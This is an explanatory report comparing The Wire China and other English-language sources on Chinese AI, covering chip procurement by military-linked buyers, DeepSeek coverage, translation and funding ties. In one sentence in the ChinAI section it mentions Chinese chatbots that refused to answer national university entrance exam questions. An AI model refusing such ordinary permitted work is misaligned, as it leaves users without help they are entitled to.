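# The Wire China and other English-language sources on Chinese AI

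## What is The Wire China, and how does it report on Chinese AI?

The Wire China is a weekly English-language online magazine about China's economic rise and its effects on business, finance and trade elsewhere. David Barboza, who won two Pulitzer Prizes as a Shanghai correspondent for The New York Times, launched it in April 2020. It regularly covers AI, along with energy, trade and carmaking. Other English-language sources on Chinese AI include the newsletters ChinaTalk and ChinAI, translations by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong and Caixin in Beijing. The Wire China's editors say it differs from other outlets in its use of data and documents, especially a database of Chinese records run by a sister company.

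The magazine comes out 45 times a year. Each issue has five or six pieces, including a cover story of about 3,000 words, a news analysis, an interview and a set of charts called "The Big Picture", along with opinion columns. A subscription costs $25 a month or $249 a year and includes a daily list of headlines on the Chinese economy from Caixin and other outlets. Non-subscribers can get a free newsletter on Sunday evenings that summarises the issue, and can read an occasional free article. Most other articles are behind a paywall.

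Barboza's staff cover China largely from outside it. In *A RARE GEM*, a 2023 profile for a Hong Kong press club's magazine, Scott reported that The Wire China had no reporters in the country because foreign media could hardly work there unimpeded under Xi Jinping. China's firewall also blocks the site. Working from abroad is less of a handicap than it sounds for Barboza's kind of journalism. His best-known work for the Times, on the hidden wealth of the former premier Wen Jiabao's family, relied heavily on layers of Chinese company filings, and reporters abroad can still get such filings. The magazine's editors also ask for at least 25 interviews for a cover story where possible, discourage anonymous sources, and print links and footnotes so that readers can see where the information came from.

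### The database

The magazine's sister company, WireScreen, sells access to a database of the same name that covers Chinese companies, their owners and their government contracts. According to WireScreen, it dates from 2019 and belongs, like the magazine, to a New York company called The Wire Digital. Barboza founded WireScreen with Lynn Zhang, who had worked in private equity. In *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting*, an essay from the magazine's early days, Barboza complained that newspapers throw away the notes, contacts and documents their reporters collect, although the same material could start the next investigation. He wanted a newsroom that kept this material, and he hoped that selling access to it would one day pay for the reporting. According to Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative (CASI), Barboza also wanted software to map corporate connections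 because he had once spent 18 months doing it by hand.

WireScreen says its database now covers more than 20 million Chinese business entities, in the press release *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The database combines the state's company registry with tools that trace ownership up to the person or government body at the top, and it flags organisations on American blacklists. Users can search corporate filings, procurement records, patents and supply-chain transactions for a company name, a person, an email address or a phone number. In March 2026 WireScreen added 37 million patent records from about a million companies, universities and institutes.

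Barboza (2025), in *China's Corporate Records*, calls China's ownership records more detailed and transparent than those of almost any other country, including the United States. He sells access to these records, so he is not a neutral judge. But a reporter in New York can still learn a lot from them, especially when combining them with procurement records, which are public notices that a Chinese state or military body wants to buy something or has chosen a supplier. A tender describes what the buyer wants, sometimes down to the chip model, and an award names the winning bidder.

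### Export controls and the Entity List

These notices matter in Washington because of export controls, the US rules on which goods may go to which foreign buyers. Since 2022 the rules have kept Nvidia, the California company that designs the most sought-after AI chips, from selling its most advanced products to China. The Biden administration saw AI as central to future warfare and wanted to keep the largest lead it could. When it barred the A100 chip in October 2022, Nvidia offered a version called the A800 that stayed within the limits. About a year later the administration barred the A800 too.

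The Trump administration has loosened the controls somewhat. Since January 2026 it has licensed some sales of the H200, a stronger chip than either of those two, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned. Beijing has blocked its companies from importing the H200, although a US official told Congress in July that a small number of sales had gone through. The controls have never applied to Nvidia's lower-end hardware.

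A stricter rule applies to buyers on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The list includes many universities and firms with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. By default, the department refuses licences for exports to the military-linked universities. Kevin Wolf, an export controls lawyer, told The Wire China that it made no difference whether the item was a toothbrush or a server: "license required, license denied".

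Sellers inside China face fewer restrictions. They may legally supply some Nvidia products to a university on the list, provided the goods come from outside the United States, fall below certain technical thresholds and do not contain too many controlled parts. So a contract between a Chinese reseller and a blacklisted university is not automatically a violation.

### Nvidia's partners in China

The cover story of 26 July 2026 illustrates the method. Nvidia sells most of its chips through firms it calls partners, and it publishes a directory of almost 1,000 of them. In The Wire China's *Nvidia's Partner Problem*, a podcast about the story, the reporter Noah Berman put the number in China at 123. The most common are "solution providers", which are mainly resellers, and manufacturers that build Nvidia technology into servers under their own brand.

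Berman compared the directory, as it stood on the day of publication, with WireScreen's procurement records. For the article's chart of contracts, he counted an award if the purchaser was on the Entity List or was a subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese defence contractor, or if the official data concealed its name, which generally points to a sensitive state body. He left out universities and companies that do defence work but fall into none of these groups. He also had to leave out partners for which WireScreen had no procurement information, so the true number of partners with such contracts could be higher.

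He found that since 2022 at least 23 of the partners, or about a fifth, had won bids to supply Entity List or military-linked buyers. The buyers included a PLA unit, subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors, and five of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", the Chinese nickname for seven universities that feed graduates into the defence industry. The contracts averaged around 1.7 million yuan (about $250,000).

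One of the 23 is the Suzhou subsidiary of Amax, a Taiwan-listed server maker that gives Fremont, California, as its headquarters. Between 2023 and July 2026, the subsidiary won more than 7 million yuan of contracts from four of the Seven Sons. The largest, for 3.25 million yuan, was for servers with chips that match Nvidia's specifications. In July 2026 it also won a tender from Beihang University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001. The tender specified four Nvidia RTX 6000D chips by name.

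Berman then used the corporate records to investigate the partners. Chinese government entities own more than 10 percent of at least 17 of them. Some have histories that their websites do not mention. Changkuai, a server firm that says it was founded in 2023, runs its site under a registration number that belongs to Hygon, a chip company on the Entity List. Changkuai's ten recent patent applications all list the same three inventor names, which also appear on patents of Sugon, Hygon's top shareholder, which the US has accused of building supercomputers for the PLA. Another partner, Rithmax, gave the registry phone numbers that subsidiaries of the blacklisted server maker Inspur also use, and at least 22 of its inventors share names with inventors at an Inspur subsidiary.

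Twenty-two matching names, together with the phone numbers and nearly identical sales copy, are much harder to attribute to chance than three would be in a country where so many people share a name. Berman does not call either firm a front, and neither firm answered his questions.

The records identify the winning bidders but don't show whether anything was delivered. Only some of the tenders asked for Nvidia chips or for chips that matched their specifications. Shandong Yiran, one of two suppliers that replied to Berman, said that none of its military contracts had included Nvidia products and that Nvidia's rules forbid it to sell them to blacklisted customers. Most of the records also don't indicate what the buyer wanted the equipment for. One exception is a request from Northwestern Polytechnical University for servers to process data from drones.

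Nvidia's spokesperson replied that any company may join the partner network, "but that does not mean they receive products from us". The spokesperson also said that China has millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use. Nvidia did not answer questions about how it vets partners. The point about the partner network is fair in general but weaker for some of the firms in the story. SinoInfo, a Beijing reseller, displays a letter from an Nvidia executive that approves it to sell data-centre products in mainland China, subject to restrictions on end users. Just below the letter, SinoInfo lists among its own partners two state aerospace groups that make missiles.

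Other newsrooms also have to judge how much a contract award proves. At Reuters, Baptista (2026) drew on 26 procurement and corporate records for *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, and used the word "bought". He reported that Northwestern Polytechnical paid 874,700 yuan for two H200 chips in October 2026. He also noted that Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. An award is therefore better evidence of a purchase than a list of what a buyer wants, but it doesn't prove that the chips were delivered. At the price Baptista reported, Berman's average contract would buy about four H200s, which would be useful to a laboratory but far too few to train a leading AI model.

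For the July story, the article is a better source to quote than the free newsletter for the same issue. The newsletter counted "more than two dozen" companies and institutions that had "sought to supply" military-linked buyers. It also stated as fact that some contracts with China's military included Nvidia components, while Berman wrote only that buyers had requested them in some tenders.

### The study of military tenders

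WireScreen published a larger study of the same kind of evidence eight weeks before the cover story. Its author, John Costello, is a former White House cyber official who now works for the company. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. About 540 of the records name a specific chip model. The A100 appears in 177 of these and the A800 in 70, together nearly half. The H100, a more powerful chip, appears in 58. Costello also traced 374 supplier firms, from large listed companies to shell companies with a single employee.

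The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) covered the study on 4 June. Its reporter, Savannah Billman, picked out cases that show how the buying works. In late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a building contract worth 2.56 million yuan that required four Nvidia workstations, among other items. The same year a firm called Sitonholy, then one of Nvidia's "elite" partners, won a 780,000-yuan contract to supply data-processing accelerators to a military cyber unit in Guangdong. Billman could not tell whether Sitonholy delivered them. But in 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned the firm for acquiring American goods in support of the PLA's modernisation, which is about as much outside confirmation as this kind of evidence gets.

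Costello found failed tenders, supplier shortages and higher costs, followed by a series of workarounds, so he does not argue that the controls failed outright. Some military buyers asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked domestic. Others rented computing time, including the PLA's logistics force, which signed a 20-million-yuan agreement with Paratera, a commercial provider. When the military sends its work to a data centre in China, there is no shipment to stop at the border.

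WireScreen announced that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, while Billman wrote in The Wire China that it had "sought" them and that it was unclear from the records whether controlled hardware ever reached the military. "Sought" is more accurate, because a record that names the A100 may be a request that nobody filled, and Costello himself reports that some tenders failed. Nvidia's spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", the type of chip in question. The full study is available only on request, so most readers cannot check the counts.

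At least this type of evidence does not depend on one company. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET report, draws on thousands of the PLA's published requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to identify the AI technologies the PLA wants. WireScreen has also continued its work, finding in a later study that Tsinghua University in Beijing had awarded contracts for A100, H100 and RTX 5090 chips between November 2025 and May 2026. It used shared identifiers and ownership ties to find other possible suppliers that the tenders did not name.

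### The rest of the AI coverage

Much of the magazine's AI coverage is broader. In March 2026 it ran *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock*, in which Rachel Cheung scored the American and Chinese industries on six factors: power generation, data centres, semiconductors, the capabilities of the models, their popularity with users, and revenue. DeepSeek is the Chinese lab whose cheap model startled markets in early 2025. According to the magazine's 22 March newsletter, the United States led on at least four of the factors. China was far ahead on electricity, since each year it adds twice as much capacity as Germany has in total. The United States was far ahead on revenue. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took in more than $86 billion a quarter from cloud computing, against less than $8 billion for Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

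In October 2026 The Wire China published Billman's *Meet China's AI Enforcers*, a guide to the government bodies that manage the country's AI rollout, and an opinion piece on Chinese plans for data centres in orbit. The July issue with the Nvidia story also had a profile of the memory-chip maker CXMT and an essay by Ruby Scanlon on whether the Communist Party can keep favouring open AI models, which anyone can download and run, once those models become powerful enough to worry it. In November 2025 Cheung wrote about the spread of cheap, open Chinese models in an article that the Hoover Institution (2025) included in a reading list.

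The records are very good for finding out who owns a company, who its customers are and where its hardware comes from, and a reporter can do that work from New York without asking anyone in China for permission. They are close to useless for judging a model. A tender can show that a university wanted four chips of a certain type, but finding out whether its researchers then trained anything worthwhile on them requires testing the models and reading the papers. Company registries also don't cover the debates among Chinese researchers. On such questions the magazine relies on interviews and outside contributors. When Beijing issued interim rules for generative AI in 2023, for instance, The Wire China interviewed Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who had just published a paper on how China makes its AI regulations.

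## What do ChinaTalk, ChinAI, CSET, the South China Morning Post and Caixin offer?

The Wire China starts from company and procurement records. The other five sources use different material, so they cover more of the debates and regulations that don't appear in those records. ChinaTalk relies heavily on interviews, ChinAI and CSET translate Chinese texts, and the South China Morning Post and Caixin have their own reporters in Hong Kong and mainland China.

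### The two newsletters

Jordan Schneider founded and edits ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He has a master's degree in economics from Peking University and used to work for the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater. ChinaTalk calls itself a "hybrid think tank and media outlet". Its staff page lists four other people, including one in the San Francisco Bay Area and one in New York.

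ChinaTalk's *AI* page lists twelve pieces from 9 September to 4 December 2025, about one a week, and the site has separate pages for semiconductors and US-China relations. The twelve include an estimate of how far Huawei lags behind Nvidia in computing power, a comparison of the Chinese and American government plans for AI, and an essay on why America builds AI girlfriends while China makes AI boyfriends. Three of the four guests named in the listing work on policy in the United States, and the fourth, Zixuan Li, spoke about the Chinese lab Z.ai. ChinaTalk therefore offers a good deal on how Washington sees Chinese AI, as well as on the Chinese industry itself. Many pieces are free, but some material is only for paying subscribers.

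ChinAI is the work of one scholar, Jeffrey Ding, an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University. Ding started from the idea that on many questions about Chinese AI "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves", and that they already publish what they know in Chinese. He translates articles from government departments, think tanks, newspapers and "self-media" (accounts that individuals and small outlets run on platforms such as WeChat). A typical issue quotes the most interesting passages with his comments, links to a full translation and ends with a few reading recommendations.

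Ding describes ChinAI as "(sometimes) weekly", but he put out eleven issues between 9 March and 26 May 2026 and skipped only one week. Topics included safety tests by CAICT, a state research institute, a university lecturer's account of teaching under surveillance cameras, and industry gossip, including unpaid training fees. In June 2025 he wrote about Chinese chatbots that refused to answer questions from the national university entrance exam. Everything in ChinAI is free, and payments are in effect donations. However, Ding chooses the articles, and the translations depend on the reliability of the original writers.

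### CSET's translations

CSET's in-house translators mostly translate documents that a policy researcher would want to quote exactly, such as standards, regulations and lists of restricted exports. They also translate some interviews and accept requests from the public. The full texts are free.

In a summary dated 19 December 2025, CSET (2025) listed five of its translations of Chinese guidelines and standards for AI. The most detailed is a February 2024 technical document on generative AI services, which lists more than 30 safety risks. Some, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, would be familiar anywhere. The document also gives guidance on how a chatbot should handle questions about China's political system and history. CSET's translators compared it with an earlier draft and noticed a new clause, which a news story would probably have left out, requiring a security assessment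 of the hardware and software underneath a model.

CSET's translations can be slow to appear. It translated the February 2024 document in five weeks, but two draft standards on training data and data labelling took almost 19 months. By then China had finalised both standards, but CSET had not found the full text of either final version in public, because China's standards body had begun to hold back new standards for months. Readers who quote one of these translations should therefore check whether it is of a draft.

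CSET was probably still translating in 2026. In December 2025 its team was working on the final version of another standard. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*, which is undated but was online by May 2026, describes a translation of draft rules on ethics reviews for AI research.

### The two newsrooms

The South China Morning Post is a daily newspaper with reporters in Hong Kong and on the mainland. Its technology stories, often written by more than one reporter, draw on company announcements, social media, the reporters' contacts and the Chinese press. Of the five sources, the Post is the best for the previous day's news. Without a subscription, readers can see at least the opening paragraphs of a story.

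Caixin's newsroom is in Beijing, and its main publication is a Chinese-language magazine, Caixin Weekly. Caixin's editors prepare English versions of the magazine's big stories, and software translates others, with a warning that the translation may contain inaccuracies. On 3 March 2025 Caixin published the same cover story both ways, four minutes apart. The machine translation, *Who Can Harness DeepSeek's Massive Traffic?* (Liu, Qu and Guan, 2025), comes with the Chinese text, which readers can show or hide with a button.

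Without a subscription, readers can see the first paragraph or two of a Caixin cover story and sign up for free newsletters, one of them daily. Subscribers also get AI-written digests of cover stories, with a summary, a list of the companies involved and a timeline.

| Source | Main raw material | How often | Where its writers work | Free to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wire China | Company and procurement records, interviews | 45 issues a year | Largely outside China | Sunday newsletter, occasional articles |
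| ChinaTalk | Interviews, Chinese sources | About one AI piece a week, plus other subjects | Mainly the United States | Many pieces |
| ChinAI | Chinese articles and reports | Most weeks | Washington | Everything |
| CSET translations | Official and technical documents | Irregularly | Washington | Everything |
| South China Morning Post | Reporters' contacts, announcements, Chinese press | Daily | Hong Kong and mainland China | At least the opening of a story |
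| Caixin | Reporters' contacts in Chinese industry | Daily news, weekly magazine | Beijing | Opening of a story, newsletters |

### How the six covered DeepSeek

DeepSeek's rise is a good test of these sources because almost everyone in the West noticed the company at the same time. The Hangzhou lab released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent, wiping out $589 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many expensive chips.

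ChinaTalk had published a translation of a long interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, exactly two months earlier. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* page dates the translation to 27 November 2024. Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, had run the original in July. The translators' introduction to *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race* calls the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

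Anyone who read it that November would have found most of the later story already there. In May 2024 DeepSeek had started a price war in China with a model that cost about one yuan per million tokens (fragments of text that a model processes), roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The saving came partly from redesigning the part of the model that keeps track of earlier text, which cut memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual level. Liang said that his team consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result, and attributed half of the handicap to model design and training and half to less efficient use of data. He said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", rather than money.

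The introduction was less reliable on how many chips DeepSeek had. It repeated analyst Dylan Patel's guess of more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, and called this "orders of magnitude" more computing power than the 10,000 older A100s the company admitted to having. By Nvidia's specifications, it would be roughly fifteen times more. Three months later, CSET's newsletter cited Patel for a figure of at least 20,000 Hopper chips. Both figures are estimates, and they could both be true.

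None of the six sources had interviewed Liang. According to a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, he had given only two media interviews by January 2025, both to Waves, and DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked for one. ChinaTalk recognised in November that one of the Waves interviews mattered, and translated it into English with notes.

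ChinaTalk followed up with another piece in its series of translations about AI labs on 9 December and an analysis of DeepSeek's strengths on 12 January. It published three more pieces between 25 and 28 January. The last, *DeepSeek: The View from China* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), translated notes from a closed-door meeting that a Chinese venture capital firm held on 26 January for dozens of researchers and investors. This gave paying readers the Chinese industry's reaction within two days. The introduction also claimed that China's AI community had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. That is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's November translation, which described ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all cutting their prices because of DeepSeek.

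The Post was also early, though by weeks rather than months. In the first days of January, *Meet DeepSeek* (Jiang and Perez, 2025) introduced the company through a New Year's Day post by Jim Fan, a scientist at Nvidia, who called it the year's "biggest dark horse" among open models. The Post had probably covered V3's release in December as well. An undated ARPU summary, *Chinese Startup DeepSeek's AI Model Outperforms Meta and OpenAI*, cites a Post report on the launch, but its figures also appear in the January story, so it may be citing that one. Ben Jiang, the Post's reporter in Beijing, also wrote a story about DeepSeek's "young geniuses", relying on insiders and Chinese media reports.

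The January story reported that V3 had taken about two months to train and had cost $5.58 million. That figure was widely repeated and is easy to misread. CSET's February newsletter explained that it covered only the final training run. Counting the chips and the earlier research, DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion. The newsletter also noted that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia, as with the A800, could still sell to China until October 2023, so the company may well have bought them legally. This was the most useful short explanation in any of the six sources, but it came out more than three weeks after the crash. CSET had covered V3 before the crash, in the newsletter's previous edition, which it put together while Trump was still president-elect.

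CSET's translations themselves offered less here. The February newsletter announced two new ones: an interview with the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu, who wants China to stop copying America's large language models, and a 2023 Chinese list of restricted exports. Both are useful background, but readers wouldn't have learned about DeepSeek from either.

Ding wrote about DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, ModelBest, in issue 296 of ChinAI, which came out around 20 January at the latest, judging by the newsletter's weekly numbering. On 3 February he joined the argument over DeepSeek and export controls, and on 24 February he covered a test of 18 other companies running DeepSeek's models for customers. Even so, he did not claim to have foreseen DeepSeek's breakthrough. "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong," he told Fortune (2025). He had been reading Chinese writing on AI every week for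 years by then, so his admission suggests that any of these sources can help only so much with forecasting.

The Wire China's main contribution was its 9 February issue. In the cover story, "Who's Who: China's AI Industry", Noah Berman profiled 52 founders, scientists, investors and officials. In the same issue, according to The Wire China's *The Next DeepSeek?* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND argued in an opinion piece that DeepSeek was a reason for smarter export controls, not for giving up on them. The magazine was not early, but it answered the question of who else in China might produce the next DeepSeek, which the others had mostly left alone.

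Barboza had hoped his newsroom's material would be reusable, and in August 2026 its sister company, WireScreen, reused the list for *Built and Owned* (2026). Sixteen of the 52 people had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its research laboratory in Beijing, and about four in five had doctorates. WireScreen added ownership data for five leading start-ups. Liang held 81.6 percent of DeepSeek's Chinese operating company, and a national AI fund held 0.28 percent. At Moonshot, a rival lab in Beijing, no government body appeared on the share register, but 18 such bodies held a combined 18.1 percent through funds and partnerships. None of the other five sources published anything comparable on DeepSeek in early 2025. WireScreen notes that Chinese filings stop at the mainland company, so the figures can miss stakes in a parent company registered abroad.

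Caixin published its first cover story on the subject, *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI*, on 10 February 2025. Its reporters apparently could not interview Liang either, but they had good access to the companies around him. The story described how High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang founded and that paid for DeepSeek, had been quietly stockpiling thousands of Nvidia chips since 2019. It also followed Yuan Jinhui, founder of the Beijing firm SiliconFlow, who worked with Huawei over the New Year holiday to get DeepSeek's model running on Chinese chips. According to the digest, Liang had advised Yuan before V3's release to get servers ready.

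The second, *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI* (2025), published on 3 March, covered the scramble that followed. Tencent began testing a DeepSeek-powered search in WeChat on 16 February and had to send users to a different app the next day because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. Industry sources told Caixin that ByteDance had bought 100,000 modified Nvidia chips from Chinese suppliers, which ByteDance denied. An Alibaba insider said that some firms with tens of thousands of chips were waiting to be bought out. A reporter in New York would find it very hard to get any of this, because company registry filings don't record chip shortages.

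The differences have lasted. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Ding translated Chinese commentary on it. That July, minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and his investors leaked, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* searched them for clues to his motives.

### Does machine translation make the translators redundant?

Chatbots can now turn a Chinese article into readable English within seconds, which raises the question of why a reader should wait for a translation from Ding or CSET. Ding addressed this in early 2024, in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, by translating an essay from the Financial Times's Chinese site. The essayist, herself a translator, gave two examples of machine translation errors.

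Her first example was from a research abstract, which said there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak more slowly. Google Translate and ChatGPT both turned this into Chinese that implied there was some evidence, if not much. In an academic paper, the phrase means the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. Her second example was a poem. She asked ChatGPT for a word that meant "imitation" and rhymed with a certain syllable, and it offered thirteen suggestions over two attempts, none of which did both. She compared AI translation to McDonald's, which is cheap, quick and popular but has not put the world's chefs out of work.

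These examples are dated, since they come from the chatbots of almost three years ago, and they concern translation into Chinese, while ChinAI's readers need translation from Chinese. Ding's better answer underlies the whole newsletter. He likened his translations to the soup noodles at a "hole-in-the-wall shop which all the locals swear by", and he offers local knowledge more than polish. A chatbot will translate any article it is given, but the reader first has to know that the article exists and whether its author is worth listening to. The Waves interview was online for four months before ChinaTalk's version appeared, and any English speaker with a browser could have read it in translation, but hardly anyone did. AI can now help with the searching too, so this advantage may shrink, but local knowledge is a stronger argument than the quality of the prose.

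Caixin's machine translations and AI-written digests can get figures, names and dates wrong. The digest of the machine-translated March story gives Alibaba's planned investment as 380 billion yuan in one place and "over $380 billion" in another, which is about seven times too much. Moonshot appears once as "Moon's Dark Side", a literal rendering of its Chinese name. The digest of the February story puts V3's release at the end of 2023, although the timeline on the same page has the right date. Readers can catch most of these errors by checking figures and names against the Chinese text or the edited English story.

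Human translators also make mistakes. In the Liang interview, Waves suggested that DeepSeek had become the industry's "catfish", and ChinaTalk's translators wrote in a note that this probably referred to a recent television drama. It more likely referred to the "catfish effect", a stock phrase in Chinese business writing for a newcomer pushing sluggish competitors to work harder.

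## Who owns and funds these sources, and what limits does that set?

The Wire China shares a parent company with a business that sells data to governments. The South China Morning Post belongs to Alibaba, which develops its own AI models, and Caixin works under Chinese censorship. CSET and ChinaTalk have taken money from the same large American funder. ChinAI depends on voluntary payments and its author's university job. These ties can influence which stories a newsroom looks for, but they rarely make a particular story false.

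### The Wire China and its sister company

Barboza hoped early on that selling data would pay for journalism, and his investors were probably more interested in the data. The magazine and WireScreen are divisions of one company, The Wire Digital, which The Wire China describes as "venture-backed". WireScreen mentions one investor in its publicity, the Silicon Valley venture firm Sequoia Capital. *WireScreen*, a page on Sequoia's site, dates the partnership to 2020 but doesn't give the amount invested. Venture investors need companies that can grow very large, and a database for governments and multinationals is more likely to do that than a weekly magazine.

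According to Sequoia, WireScreen's customers work in national security, law enforcement and trade compliance (checking that a company isn't dealing with anyone under sanctions or export bans). On 23 April 2026, WireScreen announced that it had become "Awardable" on the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, an online catalogue run by the AI office of the US Department of War. Officials assess products before listing them, so government buyers can order them more quickly. The status is not a contract, and WireScreen did not name a buyer in its announcement. In July, WireScreen added Bryan Ware, a former cybersecurity director at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to its advisory board.

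The Wire China gets its evidence of Chinese military links from WireScreen, a business whose customers pay to find such links. WireScreen applies more than 100 automated "risk flags" to companies, over 20 of them specific to China's defence industry. A reporter with access to those flags will find a military connection much faster than they will find, say, a start-up with an unusual training method. This can affect the coverage even if nobody orders a story. Stories about the PLA's purchases also advertise what the database can do.

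One good reply is that the tenders and awards are public records, so others can look for the same documents, as CSET did. In his story on Nvidia's partners, Berman also explained which contracts he counted, asked the companies for comment and printed the denials he received. He gave the total number of partners so readers could judge the proportion.

The magazine's coverage of WireScreen's research is a better test. Billman described the study of military tenders more cautiously in The Wire China than WireScreen did in its announcement, even though she had good commercial reasons to repeat the stronger claim.

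The Wire Digital also has a written policy, a one-page *Conflict of Interest Statement* dated 10 June 2024. It describes the magazine and WireScreen as "separate and independent divisions" with different employees and managers. According to the statement, the magazine's editors and reporters do not know who WireScreen's customers are or how they use the service, and WireScreen's employees have no influence over coverage. Reporters may write about any organisation, including customers and the company's own investors.

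If the company follows it, the rule about customers is useful, because reporters can't favour customers they can't identify. But "independent" is too strong, because Barboza is WireScreen's chief executive and The Wire China's page *David Barboza* lists him as a co-founder. The statement names the magazine's two editors, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Peaple, but does not mention Barboza or explain what role, if any, he has in the journalism.

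The two divisions have also promoted each other. WireScreen's *New York Times and Wire China Expose Secret Criminal Investor*, an undated press release, publicised an investigation into business deals between Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, and a jailed billionaire. WireScreen said the investigation had used its database, and offered interviews with Barboza and two of the magazine's reporters through its press office. The release may be older than the conflict-of-interest statement, and such cross-promotion is common. But when the head of the data company works on a story with the magazine's reporters, keeping the two separate depends on his judgement as much as on the rules.

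The Wire China's reports of contracts are about as trustworthy as the records they are based on. The number of these stories is a poor measure of how much of China's AI industry works for the military, because the magazine has an unusually good tool for finding the companies that do.

### Grants, sponsors and tips

ChinaTalk lists its past backers, but not amounts or dates. Its grants came from Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the Andrew Marshall Foundation, the think tank CSIS, the US-Japan Foundation and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Corporate sponsors have included the AI companies Cognition and ElevenLabs, and Accenture Federal Services, which sells to the US government. Schneider also offers advertisers sponsored content and paid interviews.

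The grant from Anthropic is the most awkward of these because the company campaigns on chip export controls, one of the main subjects ChinaTalk has written about for years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI. Its proposals include stronger efforts to keep export-controlled chips away from Chinese labs.

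At least one piece suggests that the grant did not stop ChinaTalk from publishing criticism of Anthropic. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, on Chinese reactions to a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, translates a commentator who accused the company of taking part in "America's tech-competition narrative toward China". This is modest evidence of independence, because the commentator was fairly sympathetic to Anthropic's motives and translating someone else's criticism is easier than making one's own.

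CSET has depended much more heavily on one donor. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a founding grant of $55 million over five years, recommended by Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2021 CSET announced another $42 million from the same funder, bringing its total funding for 2019–2025 to more than $100 million. It also thanked the Hewlett Foundation, the Public Interest Technology University Network and Georgetown itself. The 2021 announcement does not show who pays for the translations now.

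CSET's director at the time, Dewey Murdick, argued that this kind of funding lets researchers choose important topics without short-term project deadlines. That is an advantage over contract research. Coefficient Giving could still influence the choice of subject, since it has long treated advanced AI as a serious risk and an institute it funds will naturally study security. A donor has less room to influence the translations, because anyone who reads Chinese can compare them with the originals, and a funder's views are unlikely to change the wording of a Chinese technical standard.

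Coefficient Giving has funded two of the six sources, CSET and ChinaTalk. When they agree that a development in Chinese AI matters, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they had no funder in common.

ChinAI has no such backer to please. Its readers pay voluntarily, a model Ding compares to Wikipedia's and the Guardian's, and he also has a university post. Twelve days after Anthropic's paper came out, he attacked it in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, listing seven assumptions he considered unfounded.

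Ding's main objection was about timing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would arrive in 2026 or 2027. The new paper was about 2028, and Ding joked that next year's would warn about 2030. He also doubted that armies could use new AI abilities within weeks, because electricity took decades to change how militaries worked. And he denied that China, even with equally good models, would be better at adopting AI, noting that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

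If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a short American lead is worth less, and the risk that export controls push China to build its own advanced chips becomes more important. Ding conceded that there was some merit to one of Anthropic's worries, that Chinese rules might require a lab to tell the government first about software flaws its models find.

The issue also shows that independence from donors does not remove every source of bias. Ding wrote a book arguing that technologies like electricity spread slowly, and he cited it against Anthropic. He has a thesis to defend, even if nobody pays him to do so. One reader commented that he hardly considered whether AI might rapidly improve itself, the case where his historical comparisons would be least useful. Ding complained that many of the people best placed to criticise the paper now worked for Anthropic or hoped to. A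 grant from a company could discourage criticism in a similar way.

### Alibaba's newspaper

Alibaba announced in December 2015 that it would buy the South China Morning Post for $266 million. It completed the purchase in April 2016 and still owns the paper. Cendrowski (2015) reported in *Yes, Alibaba's Newspaper Deal Was Political* that the company openly wanted to counter Western coverage of China. Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, said that Western journalists saw everything through the lens of communism and that the world needed a plurality of views. Alibaba promised to respect the paper's editorial independence.

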